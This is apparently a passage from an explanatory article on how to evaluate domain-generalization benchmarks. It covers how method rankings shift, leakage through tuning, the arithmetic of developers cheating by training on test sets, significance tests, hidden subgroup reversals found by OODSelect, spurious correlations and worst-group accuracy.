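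Changing the pretraining also changed the ranking of ten methods. RSC, which switches off some of a network's strongest features during training, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which is meant to make a network behave alike in every domain, fell from third to eighth. SWAD came first both times. The moves are large partly because the methods are close, with the averages of those ranked fourth to tenth lying within 1.4 points of each other. The more important finding may be that most of these methods differ too little to rank.

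Leakage can also occur when researchers choose a method's settings by looking at test results. On two groups of domains in NICO++, doing so raised average accuracy by 1.3 and 0.5 points. When the same settings had to be used for three test domains, the gain fell to 0.7 and 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains.

### Training on the test deliberately

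A developer could also raise an average on purpose by training on some of the test sets. Gordienko and colleagues, who calculated how many tasks this would take under different rules, give a simple formula for the plain mean. If G₍₁₎, G₍₂₎ and so on are the largest possible gains in descending order, n is the number of tasks and Δ is the model's distance from the leader's average, the number needed is the smallest k for which

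G₍₁₎ + … + G₍k₎ ≥ n · Δ.

Suppose a model scores 60% on each of ten tasks and the leader averages 64%. The model can match the leader by cheating its way to 100% on a single task, which raises its average by 4 points. Under the win rate, the same cheat would put it first on only one task.

The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a model a perfect score on it and doesn't lower its scores on other tasks, so it overstates how easy cheating is. Even so, on the suite of 57 language tasks, only 14% of the 22 models could reach first place under the mean by training on five tasks or fewer, and only 5% could under the win rate. Models already near the top need far fewer tasks, and their developers have the most to gain from cheating.

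Resistance to cheating is only one consideration in choosing a rule. HELM, a benchmark for language models, switched from the win rate to the mean in one of its 2025 rankings because the win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to tiny differences in scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* recommends defences that don't depend on the rule: keeping test sets private, limiting how often developers can submit models, and replacing the data regularly.

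### Significance tests and other checks

When researchers claim that one model is better than another on average over a suite, a paired test across datasets can show whether the differences are consistent. In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, advice that *The Benchmark Lottery* repeats. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each dataset.
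2. Leave out ties, and rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the gains and the ranks of the losses.
4. Calculate how often random signs would give sums at least as unequal.

In the ten-task example, the five one-point differences share rank 3 and the nine-point gain has rank 6. The ranks of the gains add up to 12 and those of the losses to 9, which is as even as these ranks allow, so the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 1. A paired t-test uses the sizes of the differences and gives a p-value of about 0.42. Raising the gain on the first task from nine points to 90 would lower that p-value only slightly, because the mean would still be less than one standard error above zero.

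The Wilcoxon test can miss real improvements when a suite is small. With n datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, or 0.0625 for five. In Yu and colleagues' table, SWAD beats ordinary training on all five datasets, but its p-value is still 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The t-test gives about 0.01, but it assumes that the gains are roughly normally distributed, and five gains are too few to check that.

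Both tests also treat datasets as independent. If the gains on any two of n datasets have correlation r, their mean is only as reliable as a mean over n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent datasets. With r = 0.5, 15 datasets are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. It is therefore better to average related datasets first and then test the group averages.

A claim that a model is better on every dataset needs a separate test for each dataset, with a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

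Researchers who compare many models sometimes test the differences between their mean ranks. Benavoli and colleagues objected in 2016 that mean ranks depend on which models are in the comparison, so the test result for two models depends on the others included. Testing each pair directly avoids this. Gordienko and colleagues, for instance, compare their aggregation rules with paired Wilcoxon tests and correct for the number of pairs.

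Recalculating the average with each dataset left out in turn shows whether a single dataset is responsible for the result. In the table based on supervised pretraining, MMD comes last of ten methods, 3.8 points behind ordinary training. Without DomainNet, it is eighth and only 0.3 points behind. Its poor result on DomainNet probably came from unsuitable settings. Yu and colleagues changed the range of one setting because MMD wouldn't train properly otherwise, and in their rerun with a differently pretrained ResNet-50, MMD matched ordinary training on DomainNet.

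Leaving out one dataset at a time isn't enough if a method fails on two. With a vision transformer, MMD averages 4.8 points less than ordinary training, and dropping its worst dataset still leaves a gap of 2.6. A table of results by task makes the reason obvious:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 47.4 |
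| MMD | 86.4 | 64.4 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 47.3 |

MMD is within a point of ordinary training on three datasets but 10 to 14 points behind on VLCS and NICO++. A developer would want to find out why before rejecting the method, but the average of 67.0% doesn't show that the large losses are confined to two datasets.

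## What can the average over a single test set hide?

Even when results are reported by task, each accuracy is an average over images that may have little in common. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and 90% of its training photographs show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The background helps the classifier on those photographs but misleads it when a cow stands on sand. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three invented models. The in-distribution (ID) test set has the same 90/10 mix as the training images, and in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set half the animals are on their usual background.

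| Model | Usual background | Unusual background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 60 | 69.0 | 65.0 |
| Q | 80 | 56 | 77.6 | 68.0 |
| R | 90 | 50 | 86.0 | 70.0 |

OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, so the models seem to follow the usual pattern of accuracy on the line. But accuracy on animals in unusual places falls by ten points from P to R. If a share w of the OOD images has the usual background, then

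change in OOD accuracy = w · (change on usual backgrounds) + (1 − w) · (change on unusual backgrounds).

From P to R, OOD accuracy changes by 20w − 10(1 − w) points, which is a gain whenever w is more than a third. It would rise by 14 points if w were 80% and fall by 4 if w were 20%. The models are the same in both cases, so the direction of the trend depends on the mix of images in the test set.

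Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied real networks using the same two mixes. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, three with a spurious correlation (an unreliable link between the label and something else in the image) and three in which one kind of image was rare. When they plotted accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group, the models fell on a curve. It was more bent for the datasets with a spurious correlation. In some stretches of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. The curve also caused errors in a method that uses how often pairs of models agree to estimate OOD accuracy without labels. With spurious correlations, its estimates were systematically too high.

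A text classification experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how large the hidden difference can be. The training texts contained a cue about actors that correlated with the label. Ordinary training scored 87.0% on texts where the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% where it contradicted the label. IRM, which is meant to discourage reliance on such cues, scored 72.6% and 67.1%. Ordinary training has the higher average, 73.4% to 70.4%, when these two kinds of text and a third kind without the cue are weighted equally, even though it scores almost ten points lower on texts with a contradictory cue.

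### How OODSelect finds the hidden images

Liang and colleagues knew which group each image belonged to. Most test sets have no such labels, so Salaudeen and colleagues, whose 2025 study argued that clean lines can come from pooling unlike images, devised a search that doesn't need them. Their method, OODSelect, looks for images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

1. Train many different networks on the same ID images, and measure each one's ID accuracy.
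2. Run every network on every OOD image. Record the answers in a table Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Give each image j a selection weight s_j, where 1 means that the image is in the subset and 0 means that it is out.
4. Adjust the weights until the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images is as low as possible.
5. Calculate the correlation again for networks that played no part in the selection.

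Model i's accuracy on the selected images is

acc_i(s) = Σ_j Z_ij · s_j / Σ_j s_j.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The team therefore let the weights take any value between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to minimise

corr(acc_ID, acc(s)) + λ · (S − Σ_j s_j)².

Here S is the number of images wanted, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The team used 60% of the networks to select the images, 20% to choose among runs of the search, and the remaining 20% for the final result.

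The experiments used between 944 and 4,200 trained networks for each image task, from AlexNet to vision transformers. On Terra Incognita, with one camera location held out, the correlation across networks between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 over all 6,122 photographs but −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. The selected photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or come from an infrared camera, while the rest looked more like the training images, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

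The chest X-ray task is to detect whether an image shows any abnormality. The networks were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 X-rays and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, though the paper's full list of results gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. For each test set, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the team's threshold for a reversal. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

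| OOD test set | Images | Correlation, all images | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
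| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The reversal is therefore common on some test sets and barely present on PACS. Rank correlations further weaken the case for it. A few models with extreme accuracies can produce a strong ordinary correlation but have little effect on a rank correlation. On PACS and on the slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so most models don't show a reversal. Even for the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, it is only −0.22. Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations don't change their conclusions. This is true of the chest X-rays, where subsets of 5,000 to 45,000 images have rank correlations of −0.91 or lower.

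### Would a search always find a reversal?

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the negative correlations that OODSelect finds, because they were measured on models that the search had not used. A search through thousands of images can find some on which the better models happened to fail, but a pattern produced only by chance would disappear in new models, whose lucky and unlucky guesses would fall on other images. The result on chest X-rays also held, though less strongly, when the models used for selection and for testing came from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers.

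Salaudeen and colleagues also compared their subsets with subsets chosen in other ways. A random sample of 1,000 photographs from Terra Incognita gave a correlation of 0.89, the same as the whole test set, so a smaller sample doesn't cause a reversal. Subsets of the OOD images least similar to the training images, measured by CLIP's embeddings, often gave positive correlations too.

They also tested the images that the most models got wrong, to check whether OODSelect merely selects hard or mislabelled images. The correlation was usually near zero, as one would expect if every model fails on the same images. But it fell to −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5. On those two test sets, difficulty or wrong labels could explain part of the reversal.

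Wrong labels can produce a reversal that reappears in tests on new models. In a task with two classes, a model scores as correct on a wrongly labelled image only if it misclassifies the image. A model that recognises the true class of 80% of such images therefore scores 20% on them, and one that recognises 90% scores 10%. Any group of competent models would show the same trend, even if the images contained no misleading cue. The chest X-ray and tissue tasks both have two classes, so relabelling a sample of the selected images would be a useful further check.

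A subset on which better models do worse can also be large even if the decline comes from a small part of it. Suppose better models do worse on 1,000 images, and someone adds 9,000 images that every model classifies correctly. Each model's accuracy changes from a to 0.1a + 0.9. The correlation between raw accuracies stays the same (on the probit scale it changes somewhat), but the subset is now ten times larger. So a negative correlation on a subset with 77% of the X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on all of those X-rays. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the decline, because accuracy can fall as consistently by half a point as by 20 points.

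The controls don't include a test on new images, which would be harder than a test on new models. The search and the final check used the same images, so the results don't establish that better models would also do worse on next year's infrared photographs. Testing this requires a description of the selected images that someone could use to find similar ones. For the X-rays, the team had patient records. In the selected subset, 68% of patients were labelled "Pleural Other" (a category for less common conditions of the membrane around the lungs), compared with 61% in the full set. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant, but a seven-point difference is too small to identify the X-rays on which better models fail. For the photographs, the team asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The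 models' answers included frost and motion blur for Terra Incognita, but the team found the answers inconsistent.

Zero-shot image-text models didn't show the reversal. Their accuracy on the selected images rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations between 0.62 on VLCS and 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness. These models had not been trained specifically on the ID images, so they had less opportunity to learn shortcuts particular to those images. Another possible explanation is that they had already seen both sets on the web.

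### Test sets that reward the shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a rising line on a whole test set often means the shift has left misleading cues intact, so the test set can't be used to tell which models rely on them. In that case, the line isn't evidence that the cues do little harm in practice. The paper calls such a benchmark misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

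They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main idea that the link between cue and label must be reversed in the OOD images or be weak enough compared with the noise. A simplified version of the cow and camel example shows why. One classifier uses only the background, so it is right as often as the background matches the animal. Another uses only the animal and is right 85% of the time everywhere.

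| Share of images with the usual background | Background classifier | Animal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (ID) | 95% | 85% |
| 90% (mild shift) | 90% | 85% |
| 70% (weaker link) | 70% | 85% |
| 10% (reversed link) | 10% | 85% |

Under the mild shift, the background classifier is still more accurate on both test sets, and a researcher would conclude that higher ID accuracy brings higher OOD accuracy. The OOD ranking reverses once fewer than 85% of the OOD images have the usual background. This can happen without the link between background and class reversing, as long as the link is weak enough that a classifier that ignores the background is more accurate.

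One version of Colored MNIST is designed so that colour goes with the label in two domains and against it in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods had high accuracy in the first two domains and low accuracy in the third. With another reversed domain added, the worst result was much closer to the typical one.

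Shortcuts also occur in medical images. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A classifier that looks for the tube may miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing it at a second hospital wouldn't expose the problem if most patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes.

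When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked widely used OOD datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, most still showed accuracy on the line. This could be another reason why specialised training methods rarely beat ordinary training on DomainBed. A method that discourages shortcuts has no advantage on a test set where the shortcuts still work, and may even score lower. The researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an old link between cue and label.

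A cue that still helps after the shift is arguably not misleading if the test set has the same mix of images that a developer will meet and only average accuracy matters. But a model that relies on the tube can still fail patients without one. Misspecified benchmarks are still useful for measuring accuracy under the shift they contain. A clean line is evidence that a test set doesn't expose harmful shortcuts, but the absence of a line doesn't prove that it does, because noise or a very severe shift can also scatter the points.

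### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

None of the four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues saw across their datasets showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. Teney, Lin and colleagues thought this might be due to the models Wenzel's group chose. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), they took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each from ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, although the range of ID accuracies was narrow.

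To cover a wider range, they trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

L_diversity = Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

Here h stands for the frozen features of training image x, and ∇g_i(h) is the direction of feature change that would most raise classifier i's highest class score. The penalty is large when two classifiers respond to the same changes. As ID accuracy increased across these more varied classifiers, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then clearly declined.

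Teney and colleagues then kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for such data, because differences between the networks hid the falling trend within each one. They also found falling trends on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, where they compared ID accuracy with accuracy on the worst group.

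This is good evidence that a developer who keeps the model with the highest ID accuracy can miss the one with the highest OOD accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the trade-off is common among finished models, because the clearest trends on Camelyon17 came from classifiers trained to be unusual, and the pattern was easier to see in some networks than in others.

Wrong labels in the training data are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were correlated, with noise added to the labels at a rate of 50%. Their results depended on both the noise and the length of training:

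| Training labels | Does the network fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker |

On Colored MNIST, the relation was likewise positive with little label noise and negative with more. To fit a wrong label, a network has to memorise something about that particular image, often a detail unrelated to the class. Such details do little harm on similar images but can mislead the network when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Under their conditions, the shift makes the classifier fail on an image it had right with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

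Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. The shift pushes against those weights with average strength γ and random variation σ, and C is the classifier's highest score on unshifted images. When k is large, Γ grows roughly in proportion to k. More training data doesn't necessarily help, because at the same rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset gives the classifier more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's artificial linear example, adding noisy data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

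A noise rate of 50% is far above the error rates reported for datasets such as ImageNet, so the satellite result shows only that the effect is possible. It also suggests that developers with unreliable labels can take the simple precaution of stopping training before the network fits all the labels.

### Worst-group accuracy

If the groups in a test set are known, researchers can report accuracy on the group where a model does worst:

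worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of acc_g

With just the two groups in the cow and camel example, P scores 60%, Q 56% and R 50%, the reverse of their order by OOD accuracy. The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto other backgrounds to create four groups: landbirds and waterbirds, each on land and on water (*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2026). Most birds have the expected background. Another common test uses portraits of celebrities, with hair colour as the label. Very few of the blond people are men, so models tend to use gender as a cue (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*).

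In both cases someone had to know which cue might mislead a model and label every image for it. Researchers have tried to remove this requirement from training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains a network fully, alters each training image in a fixed way and checks whether the network's answer changes. Images that fit the shortcut share one simple rule, so the network's answers on them are stable. The network has to learn the exceptions one by one, and its answers on those change much more often. Giving these less stable images more weight in a new round of training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Training with the true group labels gave 85.8%, so the method achieved about four fifths of that gain without using the labels.

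But measuring worst-group accuracy still requires defining the groups. A model can score well on all four groups in Waterbirds and still fail on birds in fog, which aren't one of the groups. Using more, smaller groups tends to make the worst measured score too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy scores. If a model is truly 80% accurate on each of 20 groups of 100 images, its worst measured score will be about 72% on average.

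Salaudeen and colleagues have released their selected subsets and recommend using the large ones as standalone test sets. This would avoid the need for group labels, but the subsets depend on the networks used to select them, because the search picked images on which the networks with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse. The reversal was weaker when the test models came from other architecture families, which may learn different shortcuts. A new kind of model could therefore do well on the OODSelect subsets and still rely on shortcuts that these images don't expose.
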